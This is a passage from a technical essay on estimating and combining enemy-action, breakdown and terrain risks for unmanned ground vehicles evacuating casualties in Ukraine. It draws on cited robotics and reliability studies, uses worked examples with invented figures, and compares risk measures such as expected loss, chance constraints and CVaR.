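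Oerlemans and colleagues designed their planner to be cautious. For each cell, it uses the average hazard rate plus half the standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that rate is. It therefore rates unexplored ground as more dangerous than explored ground with the same average, and lowers that rating when drones scout the ground and find nothing. When the drones find a threat, the planner multiplies the rate by about 6.5.

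A drone may miss threats when it searches a route. Pilipovsky (2026), a researcher at the defence company RTX, accounts for this in *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams*. His planner measures a route's risk by the probability that the corridor along it contains no threats, including any the drones might have overlooked. For example, suppose intelligence suggests an average of 0.5 hidden threats along a route. Under the standard statistical model for such counts, the chance that the route is clear is exp(−0.5), or 61%. If a drone that would spot 80% of threats flies over and sees none, the average falls to 0.1 and the chance rises to exp(−0.1), or 90%. The ground vehicles move only once the remaining risk is below a set limit. This measure is stricter than an estimate of loss, since a vehicle can often pass a threat unharmed.

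### When the enemy learns the route

In Ukraine, the enemy's position clearly depends on what the UGV does, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as uncertain but independent of the UGV. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian forces watch the routes UGVs use, attack the vehicles with drones and destroy the roads and bridges. The chief medical officer of one brigade told the newspaper that UGVs had moved smoothly through its sector until recently, when Russian drones began to target them intensely. Any hazard rate calculated from the earlier missions would have been far too low. Some units make the enemy's work easier by reusing routes. A battalion commander said in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* that he had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year.

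Planning software could make this worse. A planner that always picks the safest route on the map will pick the same one every day until the map changes, and an enemy with similar software could work out which. The standard remedy in game theory is to choose at random. Suppose there are two equally fast tracks and the enemy has one drone team, which can watch only one. The chance of loss is 40% on the watched track and 5% on the other. A unit that always uses the same track will eventually face the 40% chance, but tossing a coin before each trip would lower it to 22.5%, wherever the enemy puts the team.

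*The Price of Covertness* (Hu, Jin and Yang, 2026) studies a more elaborate version, in which a vehicle crosses water with an uncertain current while a defender decides where to put sensors. It measures detectability by how much statistical evidence of the vehicle's presence the defender can expect to collect. With two possible sites, a defender who put all the sensing at one site chosen at random obtained about 34% more evidence than one who divided it between the two in the best fixed proportion. With four sites, the vehicle's best response was to choose at random among four routes. In an example with one fixed sensor, keeping the evidence below a chosen limit made the crossing take 12.5% longer than the fastest one. The model probably understates the difficulty of staying hidden on land, because its defender can't move the sensors once the trip has begun, whereas a drone team can.

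Choosing at random is harder to accept when the routes differ, because some casualties would travel by a route that looks worse that day to make later ones safer. A commander with one unconscious soldier to evacuate may not want to do that, and can instead try to find out whether the enemy already knows the preferred route. In the worked example, if a drone team starts watching the wooded track and the hazard rate under the trees rises from 0.004 to the open-ground rate of 0.012 per minute, the chance of losing the UGV on that route rises from 22.9% to 41.7%, which is worse than on the open route. The concealed route is so long that even a small rise in its hazard rate matters. An increase from 0.001 to 0.003 per minute on its concealed stretch would double the chance of loss to 23.7%, slightly more than on the unwatched wooded route.

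## Estimating the chance that the vehicle breaks down or gets stuck

The concealed route gives the enemy the fewest chances, but it is the hardest on the vehicle. A UGV can fail to arrive without any enemy action. A motor may burn out, mud may trap the vehicle, the battery may run flat, or the operator may lose the control link. Planners need to estimate each risk separately because each estimate requires different information. Repair records help predict motor failure, but predicting how muddy a track will be after a night of rain requires information about the soil and weather. Battery drain is fairly predictable, but a jammer can cut a radio link without warning.

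Ukraine ought to be the best source of such information. Bidochko reports that its ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 missions in 2026 by 20 August, and *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports 31,398 in October alone. But a breakdown rate also requires the number of breakdowns, their causes and the hours driven. Bidochko lists mines, drones, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain as frequent causes of loss, but doesn't give the share of each.

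### Failures of parts

Engineers usually measure reliability by the *mean time between failures*, which is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 robot models used in military and urban search-and-rescue work. The studies covered the search of the World Trade Center ruins, two years of regular use of 13 robots, and eight field tests run from Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The mean time between failures was only 6 to 20 hours. In one study, 35 failures occurred in 32 days. The main cause varied between studies. The control system accounted for 54% of failures in one, and effectors, the parts that move, accounted for half in another.

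Those machines are more than twenty years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the problem of deciding what counts as a failure remains. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, notes that the range of 6 to 20 hours depends on that definition. In two of the sources she examined, crews could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% of failures halted the robot's task until somebody repaired the robot. A UGV carrying an unconscious soldier has nobody on board to reconnect a loose cable, so a fault that a mechanic would fix in five minutes could end the evacuation.

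The simplest model treats the failure rate as constant and equal to one divided by the mean time between failures. A mean of six hours (360 minutes) gives a rate of 0.0028 failures per minute, and a mean of 20 hours gives 0.0008. Under the survival formula used for enemy action, a 45-minute trip would then end in a failure 11.8% of the time at the higher rate and 3.7% at the lower one. Even with a mean of 20 hours, only 37% of vehicles would run for 20 hours without a failure under this model.

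The failure rate also depends on how and where the vehicle drives. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* extends mean time to failure to account for operating conditions and uses the result to predict whether a robot will complete a mission. The same UGV can therefore have a higher failure rate on a steep, rocky track than on a road.

Age matters too. The *Weibull model* allows for it with one extra number:

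survival to time *t* = exp(−(*t*/η)^*k*)

Here η is the scale, the time by which 63% of parts have failed, and *k* is the shape. When *k* is 1, the failure rate stays constant with age. When *k* is below 1, the rate falls with age, as it does for parts with manufacturing defects that show up early. When *k* is above 1, the rate rises with age, as it does for tracks and bearings that wear out. The following figures, invented for illustration, use a scale of 100 hours for all three cases.

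| Shape *k* | Chance of failure in the first hour | Chance of failure in the hour after 90 hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (early failures) | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 (constant rate) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 (wear) | 0.0001% | 2.4% |

New vehicles seem especially likely to fail in Ukraine. Nazar, who commands a ground-robot unit in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, says in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine's black soil* that many models do well in trials and then fail on their first mission. He mentions overheating electronics and weak components, and says that real missions involve longer routes and less predictable ground than trials do. If defective parts are the main cause, a unit could find many of them by driving each new UGV for a few hours before using it to carry a casualty. But a few hours on a good road would reveal little if the main cause is the longer routes and less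 predictable ground.

By one estimate, Ukrainian forces use about 150 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), and soldiers often modify the electronics. Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute that brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people who can repair and alter robots within hours. This returns vehicles to service quickly but makes old failure records less useful, since two UGVs of the same model may no longer have the same parts.

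Enemy fire complicates the records further. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026) quotes a commander whose robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four, because of FPV drones and mines. Few vehicles there can last long enough to wear out. In an invented example, ten UGVs drive for a total of 200 hours, four until they break down and six until drones destroy them. Their average life is 20 hours, but the mean time between failures is 200/4 = 50 hours. The records of the six destroyed vehicles, which statisticians call *censored*, still provide evidence because each vehicle ran for a known time without breaking down.

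This calculation works only if the enemy is no more likely to destroy a UGV that is about to fail than one that is not. That is doubtful, because a vehicle that has slowed down or stopped is an easier target. Someone who later finds the wreck may also blame the loss on the drone even though a track broke first.

### Bad ground and lost links

The chance of getting stuck depends more on particular places along the route than on hours of driving. Maksym Shtrul, a company commander in Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion, says in Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* that units plan their routes in advance, but a glide bomb can leave a crater about five metres deep in the road, and a fallen tree can block a track that has no way round. UGVs also fall into holes, sink into mud and cannot cross rivers. Nazar adds that Ukraine's heavy black soil clogs the running gear after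 rain.

A planner can give each bad spot its own probability. If a route has three muddy dips and each has a 4% chance of trapping the UGV, the chance of getting stuck in at least one is 1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%. A rate per minute would be misleading here because it would make the route look riskier whenever the UGV drove more slowly between the dips.

But rain softens all three dips at once. As an invented example, suppose the chance of getting stuck in each dip is 1% on dry days and 10% on wet ones, and a third of days are wet. The average per dip is still 4%, but the chance of getting stuck on the route is 3% on a dry day and 27% on a wet one. A commander who sees only the average would be too cautious on dry days and far too confident on wet ones.

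Passers-by may be able to free a stuck UGV. In the incident near the Russian border that Mukhina reported, two local people on bicycles pulled the robot out of the mud with a rope. More often, soldiers have to do it. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes how they may have to walk several kilometres under the threat of FPV drones to recover a robot that is stuck in mud or has a dead battery. The alternative is to send another vehicle. Shtrul recalls that one of the first large robotic evacuations took about four UGVs to bring back a single soldier. An estimate of the chance of getting stuck is therefore more useful with an estimate of how long a rescue would take and how many people it would endanger.

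A mission can also fail because the vehicle loses its control link. When Rivero operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, his team regularly lost contact with it when it passed behind buildings or into ditches, and this was their most common cause of mission failure. Ukrainian units can choose between satellite links, radio, fibre-optic cable and relay drones, but Rivero writes that they still struggle to stay connected because of Russian jamming and interference from their own side. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* also identifies communications as one of the technical bottlenecks for UGVs.

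A backup link helps less when the same cause can take down both links. If two links are each down 10% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time 1% of the time. If half of each link's outages come from a jammer that blocks both, that figure rises to at least 5%.

Many outages also end on their own, so planners need to know how long they last as well as how often they begin. If a link works for 30 minutes on average and then drops out for five, the operator is out of contact for 5/35, or 14%, of the time. Shtrul says that when his unit expects a communications problem, it can move the robot into cover for a while. An autonomous UGV could keep driving without a link, but it couldn't report a rise in exposure or recommend a detour, as the commander's order requires it to.

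### Energy and remaining life

Sensors can track energy as it runs down. They can also track some faults that worsen gradually, such as a bearing that vibrates more each week. *Prognostics* uses such data to predict a part's *remaining useful life*, the time until it can no longer do its job. In a typical system, software detects a reading outside its normal range, identifies the faulty part, then predicts how the damage will grow and gives a range of possible failure times with their probabilities.

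Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Rethinking System Health Management*, argue that predicting how long a system will last is much less useful than it seems, partly because the prediction becomes precise only when little time is left to act. In one of their examples, a system loses 5% of its health per step and should therefore last 20 steps. If there is a 20% chance in each step that it loses twice as much, the expected life falls to 16.7 steps. The two predictions differ by more than three steps at the start, and by less than one only when a quarter of the system's health is left. By then, just five steps remain. If a step is a second, that leaves time for an emergency stop but not for a repair.

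Their main objection applies to vehicles that make their own decisions. A battery's remaining life depends on where the vehicle goes next, and software that predicts failures separately from the route planner doesn't have that information. It has to assume a fixed plan, which may soon be out of date, or treat every future choice as random.

They illustrate this with a rover that has 1,100 watt-hours (Wh) of charge and must drive round a crater to a charging point. The left-hand route has a 40% chance of taking 1,200 Wh and otherwise takes 600 Wh, for an average of 840 Wh. The first half of the right-hand route is equally likely to be difficult or moderate. For the second half, the rover can take either the direct way, which has the same difficulty as the first half, or an easy detour.

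| Ground on the right-hand route | Carry on directly | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 1,200 Wh | 1,000 Wh |
| Moderate | 600 Wh | 700 Wh |

A separate prediction program that treats the choice at the halfway point as a coin toss averages the four outcomes on the right to 875 Wh, so it picks the left. But the rover would take the detour if it had just crossed difficult ground and carry on if the ground had been moderate. The true average on the right is therefore (1,000 + 600)/2 = 800 Wh. The rover never runs out of energy on the right, but it runs out 40% of the time on the left.

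The example is persuasive, though part of the program's mistake comes from comparing average energy use. If it had compared the chances of running out, it would have found 40% on the left and 25% on the right, and chosen correctly even with the coin toss. But the 25% would still have been wrong for a rover that chooses sensibly.

Balaban and colleagues conclude that the vehicle's condition and its route belong in one calculation. The software describes each situation *s* by the position, the time, the charge, the motor temperature and so on, then finds the action *a* with the best expected result:

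U(*s*) = max over *a* of [R(*s*, *a*) + Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) U(*s*′)]

R is the immediate gain or loss from the action, T is the probability that the action leads to the new situation *s*′, and U is the value of a situation if the vehicle chooses well from then on. They would keep emergency responses in a separate system that engineers could test fully in advance.

One benefit is that the vehicle can work around a fault. In another of their examples, a rover's motor overheats two hours into a six-hour climb. A conventional system would stop, let the motor cool, rule out further climbing and abandon the trip. The combined planner finds that the rover can alternate two hours of driving with an hour of cooling and still arrive in time. A UGV on the steep third route might handle an overheating motor the same way, but each pause would use up some of the casualty's time.

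Software can predict a separate remaining life for each available action, so Balaban and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call prognostics "not meaningful" for vehicles under active control. *Short-term Maintenance Planning of Autonomous Trucks for Minimizing Economic Risk* (Tao, Mårtensson and colleagues, 2021) makes such predictions for a driverless truck that develops a fault during a delivery. The truck can head for a workshop or carry on to the customer, and each decision has its own distribution of failure times. In the paper's numerical experiments, choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost reduced that cost by up to 47% compared with three simpler methods. A breakdown figure on a commander's console therefore applies to one way of driving the route, and the software needs to recalculate it if the commander changes the speed.

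### Autosub and the risk of loss under ice

It is hard for an organisation to estimate the chance of losing a vehicle when it has lost hardly any. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton faced this problem with Autosub3, an uncrewed submarine 6.7 metres long that it wanted to send under the floating ice of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The centre had lost Autosub3's predecessor, Autosub2, under ice in 2005. Brito and Griffiths describe how the centre made the estimate in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*.

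Autosub3 had recorded 67 faults, about one every 5.4 hours or 32 km. Many were minor, and the average interval between faults did not show which ones could cause the loss of the vehicle. The centre asked eight outside specialists to judge 63 of the faults one by one, estimating the probability that each would cause that loss in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Its own staff judged the later faults. For the same list of faults, the specialists' average estimates ranged from 0.2% to 7% in open water and from 7% to 39% under an ice shelf. Because they disagreed so much, the centre built an optimistic model and a pessimistic one.

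To turn these judgements into a risk by distance, the centre adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from survival analysis:

survival to distance *r* = product of (1 − *P*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all faults before *r*

This method counts each fault as a fraction of a loss, whereas the ordinary method counts actual losses. The fraction, *P*, is the probability of loss that the specialists gave the fault, and *n* is the number of records that reached at least the distance where the fault occurred. For example, if 40 records reach 20 km and a fault there has a 60% chance of being fatal, the estimated probability of survival is multiplied by 1 − 0.6/40 = 0.985. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) sets out the method formally, with confidence limits.

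Before the expedition, the centre's director set an acceptable probability of loss for each of four possible sets of missions. The process accounts for the costs of buying, operating and replacing the vehicle. The first estimates of the probability of loss were far above all four limits.

| Set of missions | Acceptable loss | Estimated loss, optimistic to pessimistic | Monitored distance needed to meet the limit |
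|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The main remedy, shown in the last column, is for the crew to monitor Autosub3 over the first 30 km before committing it to the ice. In the optimistic model, the chance of survival dropped by about ten percentage points over that distance and by only two in the next 70 km, so most of the dangerous faults would appear while the crew could still recover the vehicle.

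The engineers also redesigned an actuator that had failed on mission 402 and removed that mission's faults from the data. This was only partly justified, because one of the removed faults was a network failure logged as "possibly" a side effect of actuator or motor problems, and the redesign may not have fixed it. The engineers also assumed that ten upcoming short trials would pass without a fault.

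In early 2009, Autosub3 completed three missions under the glacier. On the fourth it discovered a ridge some 300 metres high, but it hit the ice 55 km in and returned damaged. The scientists wanted two more missions to survey the ridge. Three of the centre's own experts judged that such a collision had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle, and the team added this to the model. The new estimated chance of losing the vehicle was about 5% per mission and 9% over the two. The director authorised both missions, and Autosub3 returned each time.

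The 9% estimate may have been too low. The updated model was a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.57 and a scale of 3,055 km. For a vehicle that has survived the first 48 km, the curve gives a 4.7% chance of loss by kilometre 100, which matches the published figure. But if the planned 100 km or so under the ice came after the monitored 48 km, the vehicle would have to reach about kilometre 148, and the chance of loss would be 8.1% per mission, or 15.5% for both. Autosub3 travelled 157 km and 167 km on the two missions. Its safe return doesn't show which estimate was better, because a vehicle with a 15% risk of loss would usually return.

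An army could use much of this process for evacuation UGVs. Drivers and mechanics could review past faults and judge how likely each would be to lead to the casualty's death on a given route. The empty drive out to collect a casualty could serve as the monitored distance, although rough ground might also cause new damage. *A Bayesian Approach to Predicting Risk of AUV Loss* describes a later version of the Autosub model, which adjusts the experts' probabilities for the effects of the environment on the vehicle and its support ship. A similar adjustment could allow for rain or jamming. The acceptable loss would be harder to set, because the vehicle's replacement cost doesn't reflect the value of the person on board.

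### Breakdown on the three routes

For the worked example, suppose the UGV stops for reasons other than enemy action at a constant rate on each route. The rate includes stops caused by broken parts, bad ground, an empty battery and lost links. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Minutes | Failures per minute | Rate × time | Chance of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 30 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 3.0% |
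| Wooded | 45 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| Concealed | 75 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 25.9% |

The three rates correspond to mean times between failures of 16.7, 8.3 and 4.2 hours. The first two are within the range that Carlson and Murphy found, and the third is below it. Most of the difference in breakdown risk between the routes comes from the ground. If the UGV failed at the open route's rate on every route, the longer drives would raise the chance of a breakdown to only 4.4% on the wooded route and 7.2% on the concealed one.

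Errors in the rate therefore matter most on the concealed route. If rain doubled all three rates, the chance of a breakdown would rise to 5.8% on the open route, an increase of about three percentage points, and to 45.1% on the concealed route, an increase of 19 points. A constant rate also doesn't show when the UGV is likely to stop. The battery would probably run out near the end of the climb, but a crater could stop the UGV in the first few minutes, when it could still turn back and take the wooded route.

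The 25.9% is the chance that the UGV stops, not the chance that the casualty dies because of it. The chance of death also depends on where the UGV stops, as with a fault under the ice. Enemy drones would have trouble finding a UGV stranded on the concealed route, but a second vehicle would have to climb the same steep, narrow track to reach the soldier.

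## Combining the estimates into a risk profile for each option

The commander needs a *risk profile* for each route, meaning the set of risk estimates for that route, with their uncertainty. In the worked example, the open route has the highest chance of loss to the enemy (30.2%) and the lowest chance of a breakdown (3.0%). The concealed route is the reverse (12.2% and 25.9%), and the wooded route is in between (22.9% and 8.6%). Which route is best depends on how these figures are combined and whose losses are counted.

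### Whose losses count

The casualty has the most to lose, but the other soldiers also bear some of the risk. In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, the commander picks the wooded route partly to protect them from the fire that the open route might attract. Sending a UGV also benefits them, because a conventional evacuation would take more of them out of the fight and put them in danger.

The story includes no bystanders. On a real route, a UGV that attracts drones could endanger people in a village it passes, or anyone who stops to help, like the two cyclists who pulled a Ukrainian robot out of the mud. If the software doesn't estimate the harm to them, it effectively counts that harm as zero, and a route through the village looks better than it should.

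The vehicle matters least in itself, since money can replace it. But if the unit has only one UGV, losing it could lead to the next casualty's death.

Military planners often sort losses differently. A 2023 U.S. Air Force instruction for special operations tells commanders to weigh risk to the force against risk to the mission. In a casualty evacuation these risks overlap, because the casualty is a member of the force and saving the casualty is the mission. Staff who kept a total for each could count the same death twice. In practice, they may keep neither total. Major Courtney Zimmerman complains on a U.S. Army website that leaders seldom address either risk specifically.

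Ideally, the commander would state a tolerance before seeing any figures. After seeing the profiles, a commander who likes the open route could set a limit of 5% on breakdowns, which only that route meets. One who likes the concealed route could set a limit of 15% on loss to the enemy. Limits of 25% on loss to the enemy and 10% on breakdowns would leave only the wooded route. All of these limits sound reasonable, and a commander might choose any of them in good faith without noticing the influence of the figures. Under the U.S. Army manual, planners should work within "a predetermined level of risk", but in the evacuation story the console shows the routes while the commander is still being asked for a tolerance.

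A commander who sets a limit in advance may find that no route can meet it, as happened when a strict limit in ARGUS ruled out every direct route. The commander can then relax the limit or refer the decision to a superior, but has to do so openly.

### Adding the hazards

A UGV arrives only if neither the enemy nor a breakdown stops it on the way. Adding the two percentages overstates the risk, because some vehicles that break down would otherwise have fallen to the enemy. On the concealed route, for example, the sum is 38.1%, but the true figure is 34.9% if the two hazards are independent. The correct method adds the exposure to the breakdown rate multiplied by the time, and then applies the survival formula:

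chance of arriving = exp(−(exposure + breakdown rate × time))

The casualty survives only if the UGV arrives and the wound has not killed them by then. The last column in the table below is therefore the product of the two columns before it. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Route | Exposure + breakdown | Chance of arriving | Survival of the wound until arrival | Casualty's chance of survival |
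|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39 | 67.7% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Wooded | 0.26 + 0.09 = 0.35 | 70.5% | 82.9% | 58.4% |
| Concealed | 0.13 + 0.30 = 0.43 | 65.1% | 73.2% | 47.6% |

The wooded route is safest for the vehicle, but the open route is safest for the casualty. A commander who asked for "the safest route" could get either, depending on whether the software measures the safety of the vehicle or of the casualty.

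Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework*, also define the risk of a path as the probability that the robot doesn't finish it. They criticise earlier planners for adding up risk scores along a path without justification. Such a sum can grow without limit, so it can't be a probability.

### How easily the ranking changes

The open route leads by only 1.3 percentage points before rounding. The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, for the wooded route to equal it.

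| Input | Value used | Value at which the routes tie | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the open route | 30 min | 31.3 min | +4% |
| Hazard rate in the open | 0.012 per min | 0.0131 per min | +9% |
| Hazard rate under partial cover | 0.004 per min | 0.0034 per min | −16% |
| Breakdown rate on the wooded route | 0.002 per min | 0.0015 per min | −25% |
| Time constant of the wound | 240 min | 375 min | +56% |

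The hazard rate in the open is the most worrying of these. A 9% increase is enough to reverse the ranking, and the Ukrainian reports discussed earlier suggest that the rate differs between sectors by a factor of almost a hundred. Nobody could estimate it to within 9% on a battlefield. An even smaller change in travel time would reverse the ranking, but a planner can at least measure the distance and the vehicle's speed.

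Suppose the commander knows the open-ground rate only to within a factor of two. If the true rate is half the estimate, the casualty's chance is 71.5% on the open route and 62.0% on the wooded one. If it is double, the chances are 41.7% and 51.8%, and even the concealed route, at 44.8%, is better than the open one. Choosing wrongly between the open and wooded routes would lower the casualty's chance by about ten percentage points either way. A drone sent to look over the open ground might be able to tell whether the rate is half or double the estimate, though it couldn't measure the rate to within 9%.

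A risk profile can include this uncertainty. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a planner for relief convoys that gives each map cell a range of possible success probabilities and combines them into a range for the whole route. The planner treats the cells as independent, which probably makes the range too narrow. Suppose the hazard rate in each of the 30 minutes on the open route has a standard deviation of half its value. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total exposure is 9% of its value. If they all come from one wrong guess about how many drones the enemy has, the standard deviation stays at 50%. Within one standard deviation, the chance of escaping the enemy is 68% to 72% in the first case and 58% to 84% in the second.

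The ranking also changes once the other soldiers count. The invented chances used earlier that one of them dies were 4% on the open route and 1% on the wooded one, so the expected number of deaths is 0.402 + 0.04 = 0.442 on the open route and 0.416 + 0.01 = 0.426 on the wooded one. To prefer the open route, a commander would have to count another soldier's death as less than about 44% as bad as the casualty's. The wooded route may therefore be the right choice even if the open route is slightly better for the casualty. That is a value judgement, and some people would disagree. They might think, for example, that a unit owes more to an unconscious soldier than to soldiers who can still take cover.

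### Averages and limits

*Expected loss*, the method used in the last calculation, multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results. It works only if every loss is in the same unit. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) uses money. It describes a hypothetical agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough to cover any costs the robot might cause, and defines the risk as the size of that deposit. This suits repairs and delays, but applying it to an evacuation would require putting a price on a death.

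A rough calculation suggests that the vehicle's price hardly matters. If a UGV costs $30,000, the wooded route saves an average of about $830 in lost vehicles, counting every breakdown as a loss. That would outweigh the open route's advantage of 1.3 percentage points only for someone who valued a life at less than about $62,000. The vehicle's usefulness matters more, because the two routes are roughly equal if every two UGVs that return save one more life later.

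Expected loss also doesn't show how the losses are spread. A 4% chance of one death and a 1% chance of four deaths both come to 0.04 expected deaths, but a commander might fear the second much more because losing four people could destroy the team.

A *chance constraint* instead rejects any option whose probability of failure exceeds a set limit. The planner then chooses among the remaining options by some other rule, such as speed. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) uses such a rule for damaged robots, which take the fastest route with at least a 70% chance of success. Under that rule, only the wooded route in the worked example would pass. If the required chance of success were 65%, all three routes would pass and the planner would take the open route because it is the fastest. At 71%, none would pass and the casualty would stay behind. A small change in the limit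 can therefore matter as much as a small change in the estimates.

The damaged robots were all simulated, with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Iqbal and Kumar compared software that only recommends a route with software that predicts how each route would turn out. Both could decline a mission, and both had to choose routes that fell short of the 70% minimum on no more than 5% of missions on average. The four-legged robots declined about 32% of missions with the recommendations and 7–8% with the predictions. For the humanoid robots, the figures were 57% and 35–36%. As the limit tightened, the recommending software could only accept or refuse its preferred route, whereas a planner with predictions could switch to another.

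The recommending software never received the limit as an input, and Iqbal and Kumar acknowledge that a version trained with it might also learn to switch. Their experiment is also little help in choosing the minimum. They tested each stretch of ground only twice from each starting condition, so a route reached 70% only if the robot never failed on any part of it. But the results support having a UGV pass on its estimates as well as a recommendation, particularly if the commander's tolerance changes from one mission to the next.

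A cap on the risk in each part of a route can still allow a high risk over the whole route. One mode of ARGUS, the route planner by Soares and Grilo, caps the risk only in each map cell. With a cap of 15% per cell, it would accept a path through ten cells at 14% each, although a vehicle on that path would have a 78% chance of being lost. Pilipovsky's planner caps the chance of coming too close to threats that drones have located, and among the remaining routes it favours those unlikely to contain threats the drones have not located.

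A cap also treats all failures alike. It counts a UGV that stops under the trees five minutes from the unit the same as one that burns with the casualty on board. Majumdar and Pavone consider a cap suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where losses vary in size, because making the worst losses worse doesn't affect whether an option passes.

### The average of the worst cases

Comparing the routes by their worst possible outcome doesn't help here, because the casualty could die on every route. Majumdar and Pavone similarly point out that a driverless car would never leave the garage if its only goal were never to crash. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys measures that lie between the average and the worst case. It opens with the example of a rescue robot that could get stuck on its planned route, but might reach the victim too late if it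 looks for another.

Two of these measures are common. *Value at risk* at 10% is the lowest loss that no more than 10% of outcomes exceed. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 10% is the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes. On the wooded route with uncertain delays, 80% of trips last 40 minutes, 15% last 55 and 5% last 95. With trip time as the loss, the value at risk is 55 minutes. The worst 10% consist of all the 95-minute trips and an equal number of 55-minute ones, so CVaR is 75 minutes.

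If the longest trips took 300 minutes instead of 95, the value at risk would still be 55 minutes, while CVaR would rise to 177.5. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme example of how value at risk can ignore the size of the worst losses. One option has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. Value at risk at 30% is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot using it would choose the second. CVaR avoids this mistake. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends measures of this type for skewed distributions, which include evacuation times.

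However, CVaR is of little use for a single yes-or-no loss. If the loss has probability *p* and CVaR averages the worst share β of outcomes, it equals *p*/β, up to a maximum of 1. With a β of 10%, all three routes tie at the maximum for both loss of the vehicle and death of the casualty, because each loss has a probability above 10% on every route. With a β of 60%, CVaR would rank the routes exactly as the plain probabilities do. CVaR is more useful for delays or the number of people killed.

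Someone still has to choose what share of the worst outcomes to average over, and that choice can determine which option looks riskier. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, a 4% chance of one death and a 1% chance of four deaths both have a CVaR of 0.8 deaths. Over the worst 1%, the CVaR is one death for the first option and four for the second. The worst 1% is also the hardest part of the distribution to estimate, since a unit with 100 missions on record will have had only about one such outcome.

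Majumdar and Pavone propose six requirements that any sensible measure of a robot's risk should meet. Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR meet all six. Value at risk fails one, and a popular score that adds the variance to the mean fails several.

| Requirement | Meaning | Measures that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | An option that never costs more than another, whatever happens, is no riskier | Mean plus variance |
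| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost adds exactly that amount to the risk | None of these |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the risk | Mean plus variance |
| Subadditivity | Two risks together are no greater than the sum of the two | Value at risk, mean plus variance |
| Comonotone additivity | Combining two costs that rise and fall together brings no benefit | Mean plus variance |
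| Law invariance | Options with the same probabilities of the same costs are equally risky | None of these |

The paper says that mean plus variance also fails translation invariance, but this seems to be a mistake, because adding a constant to every outcome raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

The most important requirement for a planner to meet is monotonicity, which means that an option that is never worse than another should not get a worse score. In the paper's example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely cases, and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its higher variance gives it a score of 3.75 against 3.44, so the robot chooses the second. The scouting planner by Oerlemans and colleagues, which adds half the standard deviation to the average hazard rate, could in principle make the same mistake. Suppose one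 stretch of ground always has a hazard rate of 0.010 per minute, while another has a 90% chance of the same rate and a 10% chance of only 0.001. The second stretch is never more dangerous, but the planner would avoid it because it scores 0.01045 against 0.010 for the first.

Law invariance causes a different problem in an evacuation, because it makes a 4% chance that the casualty dies exactly as risky as a 4% chance that a bystander does, unless somebody has already weighted the two deaths differently. The six requirements don't specify whose losses count.

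The verdict on a route can also change during the trip regardless of what the UGV finds. Suppose the UGV is equally likely to find dry or wet ground at the edge of the wood. On dry ground, the rest of the trip takes 20 minutes three times out of four and 100 minutes otherwise. On wet ground, it always takes 60 minutes. The average of the worst half of outcomes is 70 minutes when calculated before the UGV sets off, but 60 minutes once it finds either kind of ground. With a limit of 65 minutes, the software would reject the route at the start but accept it at the edge of the wood, whether the ground was dry or wet.

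Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar case and recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. In this example, both kinds of ground score 60, so the whole trip also scores 60. They admit that the result is harder to interpret. It is no longer the average of any particular share of the outcomes, so a commander could find it difficult to set a limit on it.

### Leaving the options without a total

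Software can also remove only the *dominated* options, without computing a total. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The commander then chooses among the rest, which is roughly what happens in the evacuation story.

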